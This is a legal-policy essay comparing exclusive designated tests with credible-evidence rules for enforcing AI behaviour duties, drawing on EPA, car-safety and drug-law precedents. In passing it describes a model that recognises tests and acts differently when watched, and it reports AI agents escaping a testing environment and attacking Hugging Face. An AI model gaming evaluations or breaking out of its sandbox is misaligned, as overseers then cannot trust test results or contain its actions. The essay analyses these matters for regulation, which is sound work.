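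EPA's answer is convincing where people can understand the limit without knowing the test. It is weaker where the test defines what the law regulates, as in a criminal case against San Diego Gas & Electric. *Test Methods Matter*, by the company's lawyers Howard, Guerrero and Ohta, gives the defence's account. Federal rules covered material containing more than 1% asbestos, as measured by a method that EPA had adopted in 1990. That method averaged the asbestos content across all the layers of a sample. In 1993 EPA published a new method that reported each layer separately, but never adopted it as a binding rule. Suppose a pipe coating has four equally thick layers, one containing 3% asbestos and the others none. The rules would not cover it under the 1990 method, which gives an average of 0.75%, but would cover it under the 1993 method, which reports the 3% layer.

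Prosecutors argued that a single layer above 1% was enough. In 2006 the trial court dismissed several charges because the government could not base a prosecution on a method that EPA had never formally adopted. The government indicted the company again and won guilty verdicts, but the judge ordered a new trial. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2009 on narrower grounds than the defence's theory, holding that a credible-evidence rule did not stop a judge from excluding samples whose unfairly prejudicial effect substantially outweighed their value as proof. The trial judge then excluded the government's evidence, and prosecutors dropped the case.

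An AI law could create the same problem by defining a harmful answer as one that a named classifier flags. An enforcer who used a different classifier would then be changing the definition, and the developer could fairly object. A definition in ordinary words, such as instructions that would materially help someone make a toxic chemical, would avoid this. The developer would already know the standard, and an expert who had read the logs could testify about whether the model's answers met the definition.

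### Stringency

The companies' second objection was that more measurement makes the same limit harder to meet. Suppose a well-run plant's daily emissions average 84 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and a regulator sets the limit at 100. If the readings follow a bell curve, the plant exceeds the limit on about 5% of days. With one test a year, it fails about once in twenty years, a rate that companies told EPA was acceptable.

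Daily monitoring of the same plant would record about 18 exceedances a year. To bring the chance of any violation in a year back down to 5%, the plant could exceed the limit on only about 1 day in 7,100, assuming the days are independent. It would have to cut its average emissions from 84 units to about 64. The limit would still be 100, but the plant would need much better controls to meet it.

EPA replied that the companies had mistaken a low chance of being caught for permission to exceed the limit. Under the Clean Air Act's definition, an emission limit applies "on a continuous basis". EPA compared monitoring to giving the police radar guns, which helps them catch more speeding drivers but doesn't change the speed limit. EPA added that if extra measurement were unfair, as the companies argued, it could not order a surprise test at a plant it suspected of breaking the law, yet the Act lets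 it order tests whenever it sees fit.

EPA also answered that many limits apply to an average over a stated period, so a brief peak is not a violation. If the limit of 100 in the example applied to a 30-day average, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 units, much smaller than for daily readings. A plant averaging 84 would then be roughly nine standard deviations below the limit and would practically never violate it, however often anyone measured. Many rules also excuse emissions during start-up, shutdown and malfunction.

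Industry compared the reference test to working out a car's fuel economy from a full tank, and continuous monitoring to reading fuel use at every instant of the trip. Van Cleve and Holman thought this comparison helped EPA, because instantaneous readings, properly weighted and averaged over the whole trip, give the same fuel economy as the full tank.

Averaging does not help where the law forbids any exceedance. For those limits the companies' arithmetic is right, and the question is whether EPA meant to tolerate occasional exceedances when it set them. Van Cleve and Holman found little support for this in the official records. Industry witnesses who had been involved in setting the limits relied on their memories of informal, undocumented conversations with industry representatives. When EPA asked for examples of limits that a well-run plant could not meet, it received a statistical reanalysis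 of old data and a one-page graph. Van Cleve and Holman note that the companies may have had a reason to hold back, since naming a limit they could not meet would have invited enforcement.

EPA also cited a study as evidence that plants could meet the limits. It covered plants with sulphur dioxide monitors in one EPA region, and 95% of them were within their limits about 97% of the time. The remaining 3% included periods when the rules excused the excess. But 3% of a year is 11 days, and an annual test would probably miss all of them, so the owner of a plant near that figure had good reason to fear the change. The D.C. Circuit declined to settle the matter in 1998, holding that the companies' challenge involved "too many imponderables" and that a real enforcement case would show whether the new evidence had altered a particular limit.

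The hypothetical AI limit of 1 in 10,000 is a rate, so it works like an average. Reading more conversations gives a more precise estimate of the rate without making the limit harder to meet. But a developer with hundreds of millions of conversations would almost certainly break a ban on any harmful answer, even if a short test found none.

A rate limit can still become stricter if the enforcer measures it on different material. Suppose legislators chose 1 in 10,000 because the best models achieved that rate on the designated test. If real users ask trickier questions than the testers did, applying the same limit to conversation records would require more than legislators had reason to think possible. The D.C. Circuit raised a similar concern in *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), warning that a significant difference between the techniques used to set a standard and those used to enforce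 it "raises serious questions about the validity of the standards". EPA responded that the court was discussing how an agency justifies a new limit and never required an exclusive test. That seems a fair reading, but someone enforcing an AI rule with conversation records should still expect to explain how the requests in them compare with the test requests used to set the limit.

### Equal treatment and selective enforcement

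Under a common test, every developer faces the same questions, scoring and pass mark. If other evidence counts, officials have to choose whose records to examine and which findings to pursue, and they could use that choice against a company they dislike. Evidence also builds up unevenly, because a developer with thorough logs and an active red team will hold more damaging material than a careless rival that hardly looks for problems.

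Companies told EPA that monitoring data would reveal many minor violations and lead to a flood of lawsuits by the agency and citizens. EPA replied that it generally saved lawsuits for serious cases, such as violations that threatened health, lasted a long time or formed a pattern. It had seen no increase in citizen suits in five states whose rules already allowed credible evidence.

However, a company cannot rely in court on an agency's general policy of restraint. In *Chrysler*, the Sixth Circuit refused to accept a similar assurance. The car safety agency had promised not to count a failed government test against a manufacturer that had a passing result from a properly conducted test, if differences between test dummies explained the failure. The court called this promise "illusory" because the agency itself would decide whether the dummies explained it.

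A better reply is that an exclusive test leaves officials much of their discretion. Somebody still decides which companies to test and when, and a court can examine the evidence under either rule. Allowing more than one kind of evidence can also protect the accused. A developer that failed a test because of a badly written prompt could use its conversation records to show that its model behaved well in practice. Howard and colleagues recount a 2003 case in New Mexico in which an environmental group asked the court to disregard a utility's reference-test results, arguing that the utility's monitors had already proved the violations. The court refused, so the utility could use the tests in its defence.

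The objection that some developers keep more records than others is harder to answer, because an enforcer can use only the records that exist. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to keep the same records, which would also stop developers from gaining an advantage by not looking for problems.

### Kaiser Steel, Chrysler and the drug compendium

The closest precedent for an exclusive test is *United States v. Kaiser Steel*, which a federal district court in California decided in 1984. The case concerned the opacity of smoke, or how much light it blocks. EPA's reference test, Method 9, has a trained observer judge the plume by eye with the sun at a suitable angle. EPA had no Method 9 results for many of the disputed days and offered expert testimony instead. By EPA's account, the court rejected the testimony and held that the agency could prove violations only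 on days when someone had done the test. *The Clean Air Act's Credible Evidence Rule*, a 1999 student note in the Vermont Law Review, points out that the published record contains only the court's order.

*Kaiser Steel* interpreted EPA's regulations, not the Clean Air Act, and it has lost most of its authority. In 1990 Congress told courts setting penalties to consider how long a violation lasted "as established by any credible evidence". A Senate committee report said that this overruled *Kaiser Steel*. Industry lawyers read the statute to mean that other evidence could show how long a violation lasted, but only the reference test could prove that it had begun. Later courts mostly accepted monitoring data, but in 2005 the Eleventh Circuit refused to let such data prove smoke violations at an Alabama power plant from before May 1999, when the state adopted its own credible-evidence rule.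 A named test may therefore remain the only accepted proof until someone changes the regulation that names it.

*Chrysler* concerned a rule requiring cars to have passive restraints, such as airbags, which protect people without any action on their part. The government would crash a car with a dummy inside and measure the forces on the dummy. But its specification allowed the dummy's neck to be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which significantly changed the force measured at the head. The governing statute required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". The Sixth Circuit held that a compliance test was objective only if it

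- could produce identical results when someone exactly duplicated the conditions,
- could demonstrate compliance decisively through a rational procedure, and
- relied on instrument readings, not on people's opinions.

The court struck down the dummy specification and ordered the agency to delay the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it issued a better specification. The ruling depended on whether the test gave consistent results. The court did not decide whether the dummy was a good predictor of human injury, and a test can give consistent results but still be a poor guide to real crashes. When the D.C. Circuit summarised *Chrysler* in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), it said the dummies had also failed to replicate several characteristics of the human body, but that was not the basis of the *Chrysler* ruling.

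Judge William Miller, dissenting in part, argued that the statute separated a safety standard from the method of checking it and required only the standard to be objective. Miller also thought that the government could make manufacturers help develop the tests, and that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that promised to save lives. Carmakers did not have to begin phasing in automatic restraints until the 1987 model year, though Congress and later administrations caused much of that delay.

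US drug law has the clearest working example of an exclusive test. Under section 501(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug sold under a name listed in an official compendium, such as the United States Pharmacopeia, is adulterated if its strength differs from the compendium's standard or its quality or purity falls below it. The Act requires officials to determine this using the compendium's own tests or assays (laboratory procedures for measuring a substance). An inspector might use a quicker method to choose which tablets to examine, but officials must use the compendium's assay to determine whether those tablets are too weak.

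The Act also covers cases where the compendium's assay is missing or inadequate. The government must first notify the body that revises the compendium. If that body does not prescribe a sufficient test within a reasonable time, the government must prescribe one by regulation. The exclusive rule applies only to strength, quality and purity. A drug is also legally adulterated if the manufacturer did not follow good manufacturing practice, and inspectors can prove that from factory records without finding anything wrong with a tablet.

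*Kaiser Steel* depended on the wording of EPA's regulations, *Chrysler* on the statutory word "objective", and the drug rule on an explicit instruction from Congress. These authorities show that a legislature can make a test exclusive, but not that naming a test always makes it exclusive.

### The tests that AI law would need

For the same approach to work in AI, each duty about a model's behaviour would need a test that measures what the duty is about, that developers can run themselves, and that somebody keeps up to date. Few duties have one. The table covers the main examples from current laws and one from a bill before Congress.

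| Duty | Is there an agreed test? | What an enforcer would use, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or report an incident on time (California) | None needed | Documents and dates, with some argument over which incidents qualify |
| Refuse prohibited questions (Chinese national standard) | Yes | A sample of 300 questions, of which the service must refuse at least 95% |
| Follow one's own safety framework (California) | Only if the framework names one | Each developer chooses its own tests and pass marks |
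| Evaluate a model, including by adversarial testing (EU) | Only the kind of test | No common prompts, scoring or pass mark in the AI Act |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risk (EU) | No | Agreement on what to measure and how much risk is acceptable |
| Achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk (proposed FRONTIER Act) | No | Each verifier would propose its own methods for government approval |

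The clearest cases are process duties, which need no test of the model, and a refusal rule about a narrow, countable behaviour. The shortage of tests is worst for the severe risks that motivate many of these laws, because it's much easier to count refusals than to measure how much a model increases the chance of a biological attack.

Publishing a test is also riskier in AI than in drug law, because a developer can train a model on the published prompts until it passes, whereas a manufacturer cannot change a tablet just by reading the assay. A regulator could publish the types of prompt, the scoring method and the pass mark but keep the prompts themselves secret. The developer could then practise on similar prompts, but its result might differ from the regulator's.

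The invented test, which uses 5,000 prompts and allows no harmful answers, shows how large that difference could be. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 complies with the limit but has about a 39% chance of giving at least one harmful answer and failing. If the developer and the regulator each ran the test once on fresh prompts, they would get opposite results about 48% of the time. A longer test with a suitable pass mark would be more reliable. But a person or another program would still have to judge which answers were harmful, and the *Chrysler* court wanted instrument readings to avoid depending on opinions.

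Someone would also have to replace the test as models and methods of misuse changed. Drug law gives that task to the compendium's revisers, and the government can step in if they fail to do it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the EU's system of harmonised standards, which create only a presumption of compliance.

If a legislature made designated tests the only accepted proof now, it would suspend enforcement of most duties about model behaviour until somebody wrote the tests, much as *Chrysler* delayed passive restraints. Defenders of the position can accept that result for fines, on the principle that a government should not punish a company for missing a target that the government cannot yet measure. That principle is much harder to defend when the government wants to stop a model that it has good reason to think dangerous.

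## The case for accepting any credible evidence

A credible-evidence rule would let an enforcer prove a violation with any relevant and reliable evidence, even if nobody has run the designated test. Its supporters worry mainly about the time between tests. A limit on harmful answers applies every day that people use a model, but a test shows only how the model behaved that day. If only the test can prove a violation, a developer can exceed the limit on every other day without penalty, even when its own records plainly show that it did.

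US regulators had this problem with factories and power plants, and EPA's 1997 rule is the closest precedent for a credible-evidence rule in AI.

### Inspections once a year, tests every five

EPA began its argument for the rule with a 1990 report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress. Citing that report, EPA said that officials inspected major polluters about once a year and that reference tests typically took place once every five years. Pennsylvania officials had estimated that continuous monitoring might be 50 times more likely than inspections to detect a violation. Frequent testing would have been expensive, because a reference test could cost up to $100,000 and take a week or more.

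The tests could also make a plant look better than it did on an ordinary day, because companies typically scheduled and ran them and could fine-tune the equipment beforehand.

Many plants already had instruments that recorded emissions around the clock. In the 1970s, EPA said it would not bring cases based only on data from some of these monitors, partly because of doubts about their cost and accuracy. The monitors had improved considerably by the 1990s, and EPA studies from 1986 and 1988 had found their data highly reliable. But some of EPA's regulations still named a reference test as the way to determine compliance, and after *Kaiser Steel*, companies could argue that courts had to ignore all other evidence.

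### What Congress changed in 1990

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act let courts use any credible evidence of how long a violation had lasted, and other provisions also relied on evidence from more than occasional tests. Companies had to certify whether their compliance was continuous or intermittent, which nobody could do from one test in five years. If EPA notified a company of a violation and made an initial showing that its cause had probably continued, the law presumed that the violation had continued unless the company proved when it had returned to continuous compliance.

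Even so, EPA based its rule mainly on an older provision, section 113(a), which lets it act against a violation "on the basis of any information available". Trade associations replied that this provision covers only the decision to start a case, not what evidence can prove one. Howard and colleagues, the defence lawyers from the San Diego asbestos case, call EPA's position incoherent. They argue that if the agency had always had this authority, it did not need to spend four years writing a rule and pressing the states to copy it. EPA explained that the Act had never limited the evidence it could use, but that courts and companies had read a limit into its regulations, which it could remove by amending them. This answers most of the objection, because an agency can have a power under a statute and still restrict itself by regulation.

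### Would the plant have passed?

EPA published the final rule in February 1997, adding nearly identical wording to five sections of its regulations. Under that wording, nothing in those sections prevents "the use, including the exclusive use, of any credible evidence" relevant to whether a plant would have complied if someone had performed the appropriate test. Because of the words "exclusive use", an enforcer can prove a violation without any reference-test result.

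Under the rule, the reference test is still the benchmark, even when nobody performs it. Other evidence counts if it helps to show whether the plant would have passed the test at the time of the alleged violation.

EPA's main example was smoke, which Method 9 measures using a trained observer in suitable sunlight. A continuous opacity monitor shines a light across the inside of the smokestack to a mirror and measures how much comes back. It works at night, and EPA considered it accurate enough to use its data in certifying human observers. An enforcer with monitor readings from a particular afternoon therefore doesn't have to prove that the sun was shining, because the readings show what an observer would have found in suitable light.

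A monitor can substitute for an observer because both measure the same property over the same period. EPA said that data from another method would not change the limit if they kept the same property and period and were related to the reference test. Alabama's smoke limit was 20% opacity averaged over six minutes, and a monitor can report that average.

Evidence that does not measure emissions can also count, but it must be linked to what a reference test would have shown. For example, if a plant ran with its pollution controls off, an expert could testify that a reference test under those conditions would have shown a violation. The company could then challenge the expert's reasoning.

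The rule did not require anyone to collect new data, and it did not change the burden of proof. EPA's 1993 proposal had listed types of evidence that courts should presume credible, but the agency dropped the lists and let courts decide what was credible. EPA's press release, *Clean Air Act Credible Evidence Rule Finalized* (1997), gives witness testimony and engineering analyses as examples alongside monitoring data. EPA also said that a properly conducted reference test would generally remain the best evidence about the period in which it took place.

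Two months later, *Interim Policy and Guidance on the Use of "Credible Evidence" in Air* (Herman, 1997) explained how EPA's regional offices should apply the rule. Herman, an EPA assistant administrator, withdrew earlier policies that had limited the use of continuous-monitor data. Some of them had suggested that certain information could justify a formal notice of violation but could not prove the violation. Herman called this distinction "artificial" and abolished it, so the same monitor readings could now be used for both. For at least a year, EPA would treat every case that relied on such evidence as nationally significant, which meant that regional lawyers, who could otherwise settle cases on their own, would need headquarters' agreement.

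### How courts have used the rule

Some courts had accepted other evidence before EPA finished the rule. In *Sierra Club v. Public Service Company of Colorado* (1995), an environmental group alleged that a coal-fired power plant had violated a 20% opacity limit over 19,000 times in five years. The state's regulation named only Method 9, a test that an observer had to perform at the plant every six months, and the group had no right to enter the plant to run it. A federal district court let the group rely on data from the plant's own continuous monitor. The court reasoned that citizens could hardly enforce the law otherwise, and according to Howard and colleagues, it noted that even the plant's owner considered the data reliable. The company eventually settled, agreeing to pay a multi-million-dollar penalty and install pollution controls.

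In a Hawaii case two years later, a business downwind of a cement plant had no continuous record of the dust, so it relied on earlier notices of violation, the cement company's internal memoranda and a computer model of the emissions. The court found the combination credible. A case against an AI developer might well resemble this one more than the Colorado case, with internal messages and estimates in place of a calibrated instrument.

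In *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the trade associations' challenge as unripe, or still too abstract to decide. The court left the stringency dispute for a later enforcement case, and the rule stayed in force. The judges asked whether all of the roughly 130 reference tests would remain benchmarks, and they called EPA's requirement that other evidence be "related" to a test result "highly abstruse".

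The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, raised the stringency argument in an Alabama case. It conceded that smoke from its Colbert plant had exceeded 20% opacity 8,933 times between 1997 and 2002. Each exceedance was a six-minute average, so they totaled about 893 hours. Method 9 observations covered between 2 and 30 hours a year at a typical plant, less than 0.5% of its operating time, and a former state official testified that an observer was very unlikely to be present during an exceedance. The state had excused plants if their monitors recorded excess smoke for no more than 2% of operating hours in a quarter, or about 44 hours for a plant running without a break. TVA said this allowance made up for the much closer scrutiny that came with continuous monitoring.

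In *Sierra Club v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2005), the Eleventh Circuit called this "a brassy argument". The judges found nothing to suggest that regulators had set the 20% limit expecting weak enforcement to let plants exceed it. They also held that Alabama could not add a 2% exception without EPA's approval.

But the environmental groups lost their claims over smoke emitted before Alabama adopted its own credible-evidence rule in May 1999, because the state's regulation said that Method 9 "shall" determine compliance. EPA's own rule dated from 1997 but covered only federal enforcement, so private groups could not rely on it for the earlier smoke. Government immunity also protected TVA from civil penalties, though the groups could still seek an order to stop later violations. A legislature that wants enforcers to use records of an AI model's behaviour should say so from the start and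 specify who may use them.

Other companies have had little more success disputing violations shown by their own monitors. Georgia Power argued that its monitors were unreliable but offered no Method 9 results to contradict them. A district court rejected the argument, though an appeals court later reversed the decision on other grounds. Two federal courts in Pennsylvania also accepted continuous-monitor data. In 2009, however, an Illinois court refused to let the buyer of a chemical plant use the rule in a contract dispute with the seller. The court held that the buyer could use only the methods specified in the plant's permit to prove that the plant had violated it.

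Howard and colleagues conclude that the rule has found a "niche application" in replacing infrequent tests with continuous-monitor data. They represented a defendant, but most of the cases fit their description. Courts have accepted other evidence most readily when a reliable instrument measured the same thing as the reference test. The rule did not help the government defend its samples in the San Diego asbestos prosecution, where the two methods did not match in this way.

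### Applying the rule to an AI model

The problem of long gaps between tests is at least as serious for AI. A developer might run a designated test once, before release, and people then use the model constantly. The systems that run the model already process every request and answer, and many developers screen this traffic for misuse. An enforcer who could use only the test would have to ignore most of what is known about the model's behaviour.

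The hypothetical question from EPA's rule can be put to the invented chatbot, which passed its 5,000-prompt test before release. Suppose that employees later read 50,000 conversations in the hazardous category and find 20 harmful answers, a rate of 4 per 10,000. If users' requests resemble the test prompts and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that the model would get through 5,000 fresh prompts without a harmful answer is

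(1 − 0.0004)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135, or about 13.5%.

The model would probably have failed. The sample might overstate the true rate, but even if that rate were 2.4 per 10,000, roughly the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, the model would have only about a 30% chance of passing. On the balance of probabilities, the records would prove that the model was out of compliance in the month they came from. The pass before release would be a weak defence because it concerns an earlier period.

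However, making the test the benchmark changes what the regulator has to prove. A model is more likely to fail the test than pass it only if its true rate exceeds about 1 in 7,200. A model with a rate of 1 in 8,000 breaks the written limit of 1 in 10,000, but would pass the test about 54% of the time. A regulator who could prove that rate precisely would win if it had to show that the model exceeded the limit, but lose if it had to show that the model would have failed the test. A legislature that borrowed EPA's wording would need a test whose pass mark closely matched the limit, or enforcers and developers would argue about the difference.

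The same records can clear a developer. Suppose another company's model gives 30 harmful answers in a million comparable conversations, less than a third of the permitted rate. It still has about a 14% chance of failing the 5,000-prompt test through bad luck. Under an exclusive test, that failure would be conclusive. Under a credible-evidence rule, the company could present its records and argue that the test result was a fluke. EPA described its rule as putting companies and enforcers on "the same evidentiary footing", which would benefit a developer with good logs and a model that meets the limit.

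### Where the comparison with emissions breaks down

Air-pollution cases were easier to prove because the evidence came in agreed units. Monitors measure opacity as a percentage, using a calibrated light source. The harmfulness of a chatbot's answer has no comparable unit, so reviewers and classifiers may each apply a different standard. A dispute over their findings could then resemble the asbestos case.

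The difference is smaller for some duties than for others. It is fairly easy to count how often a service refused a question. Air-pollution law also relies on convenient substitutes. The Eleventh Circuit explained that opacity is not itself a pollutant, but an indicator regulators use for how much visible particulate matter a plant is releasing. AI regulators could agree on a countable indicator and a scoring guide, then check reviewers' scores against each other. This would be much harder for catastrophic risk, where the harm may never have happened, so there may be no past cases to count.

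Another problem is that most AI duties concerning a model's behaviour have no agreed test. EPA had about 130 reference tests, so it could ask whether a plant would have passed the relevant one. Without a test, an enforcer could still apply the evidence directly to the duty, as the EU's free evaluation of evidence allows. But courts would lack the benchmark that EPA relied on when it denied that new evidence made its limits stricter, and they would have to decide in each case what "adequate" mitigation meant.

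A credible-evidence rule is also of little use if nobody keeps the evidence. The Colorado and Alabama plaintiffs succeeded as far as they did because the plants had continuous monitors, and the Alabama plant's permit required it to report the readings every quarter. EPA had proposed its evidence rule together with new monitoring requirements, which it later moved to a separate rule. In 2024 EPA made continuous monitors the only way for coal- and oil-fired power plants to show that they met a limit on particulates, in effect making the monitor the designated test. EPA (2026) repealed that requirement in February, saying that the older rules from 2012 still protected the public. According to the National Law Review, plant owners may again choose other methods, including quarterly smokestack tests. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), a campaign group, objects that continuous monitoring is far better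 at ensuring compliance and costs little. The repeal did not change the 1997 rule, but an enforcer will have fewer readings to bring to court from any plant that returns to quarterly tests. An AI developer that kept no logs, or deleted them after a few days, would similarly leave an enforcer with less evidence.

The comparison is weakest for a model that can recognise a test (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently during it. Suppose such a model gives users harmful answers but refuses the same requests from a tester. The developer could hand over logs full of harmful answers and still argue, correctly, that the model would have passed the designated test. EPA's wording, read literally, would then protect the developer when the test was most misleading.

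Air-pollution regulators dealt with a milder version of this problem, since companies could adjust their plants before a test. EPA's hypothetical question seems to concern the plant as it was running on the day of the alleged violation, not as engineers might have prepared it for an inspector. An AI law could adopt that reading explicitly, so that the question is whether the model would have passed if it had behaved as it does with any other user. Logs from real use would then be highly relevant. The drawback is that a developer whose model passed the real test could not be sure that it had complied, and supporters of an exclusive test want most to preserve that certainty.

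## Rules that match the evidence to the sanction or the duty

Under an exclusive test or a credible-evidence rule, the same kinds of evidence can prove a violation whatever sanction the enforcer seeks. Several compromises could instead require stronger evidence for harsher sanctions, or different kinds of evidence for different duties. A legislature can also avoid much of the argument over how models behave by imposing process duties, because an enforcer can often prove a breach of these from documents.

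### Stronger evidence for heavier sanctions

Under a graded rule, weak evidence is enough for a step that does little damage if the enforcer is wrong. In the invented chatbot case, a screenshot could justify only a request for logs. Stronger evidence might justify a retest, or a temporary limit on the hazardous topics the chatbot may discuss. The regulator would need its strongest evidence for a fine or an order to withdraw the model. EPA's policies on monitor data made a similar distinction until 1997.

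How strong the evidence should be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the developer broke the rule. Let Cw be the cost of acting wrongly, against a developer that complied, and let Cm be the cost of missing a violation. If the regulator acts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × Cw. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × Cm. Acting has the lower expected cost when

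p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cw,

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm).

This applies Kaplan's formula for verdicts to each step separately. If wrongly fining a developer is four times as bad as letting a violation go unpunished, the regulator should be more than 80% sure of the violation before it imposes the fine. If a mistaken temporary limit does one ninth as much harm as leaving a dangerous model unrestricted, being 10% sure that the model is dangerous is enough. An 80% threshold is stricter than the balance of probabilities, which applies under SB 53.

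The same kind of evidence can justify different steps, depending on how much of it there is. Suppose employees read 10,000 hazardous conversations and find two harmful answers. A model at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least two about 26% of the time, so the finding is weak evidence of a violation but a good reason to read more conversations. The larger sample described earlier, with 20 harmful answers in 50,000 conversations, is much stronger evidence because a model at the limit would produce at least that many in fewer than one sample in a million.

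The formula can set a lower threshold of proof for a harsher sanction. A fine punishes past conduct, and a regulator usually loses little by taking a few more months to gather proof. Withdrawing a model also prevents future harm, so missing a violation could be disastrous if the model might help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold for withdrawal could then be far lower than for a fine, even if withdrawal cost the developer more. This would justify the lower standards that apply to the EU's interim measures and, it seems, to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

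The drawback of a threshold as low as 10% is that nine in ten developers whose cases only just reach it have done nothing wrong. A temporary limit could still cost them heavily, because a model may have only months on the market before a newer one replaces it. Keeping the limit short and holding a hearing quickly would reduce that cost, and so justify imposing the limit at a lower threshold.

California's investigation of OpenAI shows an enforcer escalating one step at a time. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The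 department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is true, the state had to decide whether to sue without the evidence its subpoenas should have produced. The EU's fines for incomplete or misleading replies are meant to prevent this.

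### Why people disagree about the costs

Mistakenly withdrawing a model hurts the developer and everyone who relies on it, while missing a violation may hurt people who have never used the model. Each group has reason to think its own loss is larger. The losses are hard to compare because regulators have no market price for working out how many weeks of lost access to a useful model are worth one avoided injury.

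For catastrophic risks, there may be no past cases from which to estimate Cm, and small disagreements about the future can move the threshold a long way. If one official thinks that missing a violation is as bad as acting when there was none, the threshold is 50%. A colleague who thinks it is 100 times as bad would act when the probability of a violation is about 1%. They could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to suspend the model.

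Under the EU law principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, no more restrictive than necessary, and not clearly more burdensome than beneficial. The principle does not quantify burdens or benefits, and Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, point out that regulators have no method for deciding when requiring an AI evaluation is proportionate. This leaves more room for officials' own value judgments, and for rules that are too weak or too burdensome. Requiring an evaluation is one of a regulator's milder measures, so the problem is probably worse for fines and withdrawals.

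A legislature could write a standard of proof for each sanction into the law. Developers would know in advance how much evidence the regulator needed, and officials could not lower the standard for a company they disliked. But the legislature would be deciding how serious a mistaken sanction or a missed violation would be in every future case, including some it could not foresee.

### Set tests for standards, road records for defects

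US car safety law uses different evidence for different duties. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the government act against a vehicle that failed a federal safety standard or had a safety-related defect. The standards come with set tests, which the *Chrysler* court required to be objective. A car that passes every test can still have a defect, and the government can prove the defect from what happened on the road. The manufacturer must then notify owners and, since amendments in 1974, fix the problem at its own expense.

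The leading case on defects is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*. General Motors (GM) had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of three-piece wheel that sometimes broke suddenly. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks, especially with campers. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 wheel failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have obtained 707 statements reporting 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner known to have complained.

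The D.C. Circuit held that a component is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee but excluding those from ordinary ageing and wear. The trial judge had ruled for the government without a trial, holding that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever their cause. GM argued on appeal that only failures within the weight limits in its owner's manuals should count. The D.C. Circuit rejected both definitions.

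The court accepted that the government could prove a defect "exclusively on the performance record", without finding an engineering fault. For a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government needed only to show a significant number of failures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later summarised the rule in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), saying that "significant" means more than a trivial number and need not be a substantial share of the total. Courts then presume that the failures happened in normal use unless the manufacturer proves that they resulted from gross and unforeseeable abuse or neglect.

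The appeals court still overturned the government's early victory in *Wheels*. Some of the government's own witnesses had loaded their trucks far beyond the intended weight, so the court sent the case back to let GM try to prove gross abuse. The judges thought the government might well win at trial, partly because a plate fixed to each truck listed a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels were rated for no more than 6,700.

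An AI law could use the same division. Passing the test would show that the invented chatbot met the standard, but the conversation records could still prove a defect, which the company would have to disclose and repair. A developer might argue that the harmful answers went only to users who took extraordinary steps to defeat its safeguards. Under the *Wheels* approach, the developer would have to prove that and could not excuse failures caused by tricks it should have expected.

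Defect cases can take years to resolve. The government began investigating the wheels after a complaint in September 1968, and almost seven years later the courts still had not decided whether they were defective. By then Congress had responded to the problem with the 1974 amendments, which let the government order a provisional warning to owners while the manufacturer was still contesting the case in court. This is a graded rule within the defect track, because a mistaken warning costs far less than a mistaken recall.

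### Why the complaints failed in the X-cars case

Thirteen years after *Wheels*, the government lost *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988) in the D.C. Circuit, a case that relied mainly on drivers' complaints. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) alleged that the rear brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars locked too early and made the cars spin. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that NHTSA had wanted a $4 million fine and a recall of all 1.1 million 1980 models that GM had sold.

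NHTSA claimed to have over 4,000 relevant complaints. Twelve drivers described their skids in court, and another 41 gave sworn statements beforehand. An agency expert examined a sample of 109 written complaints and found about three quarters of them consistent with the rear wheels locking. NHTSA also had internal GM documents showing that the company's engineers had worried about rear-brake lock-up before the cars went on sale. The trial took 113 court days. The judge believed the drivers had skidded but ruled for GM, and the appeals court agreed.

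The complaints failed mainly because a skid, unlike a broken wheel, is not itself a failure of the car. Any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery road, and 82.5% of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. Worn tyres, a sloping road or a lane change can also cause a spin. NHTSA therefore had to prove that the brakes locked sooner than they should have, which even experienced drivers could not judge from behind the wheel.

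NHTSA also argued that the X-car had drawn far more complaints than other models, which suggested that the car was the cause. But the agency had distorted this comparison. When it announced its initial finding of a defect in January 1983, it gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning, without explaining that it had set up the test to make the car skid. An estimated 53 million people saw the film. GM and NHTSA then received more reports of skidding in two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Of the sampled complaints that NHTSA's expert had classed as consistent with the defect, 91% mentioned the publicity.

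The government replied that GM had received about 700 complaints before the broadcast. However, GM and NHTSA together had received only 124 complaints about the brake configurations still on the road after two voluntary recalls, and 611,651 cars had those configurations. That rate was similar to the rates for models that NHTSA had investigated and cleared. An AI regulator that publicises an early suspicion could spoil its later evidence in the same way.

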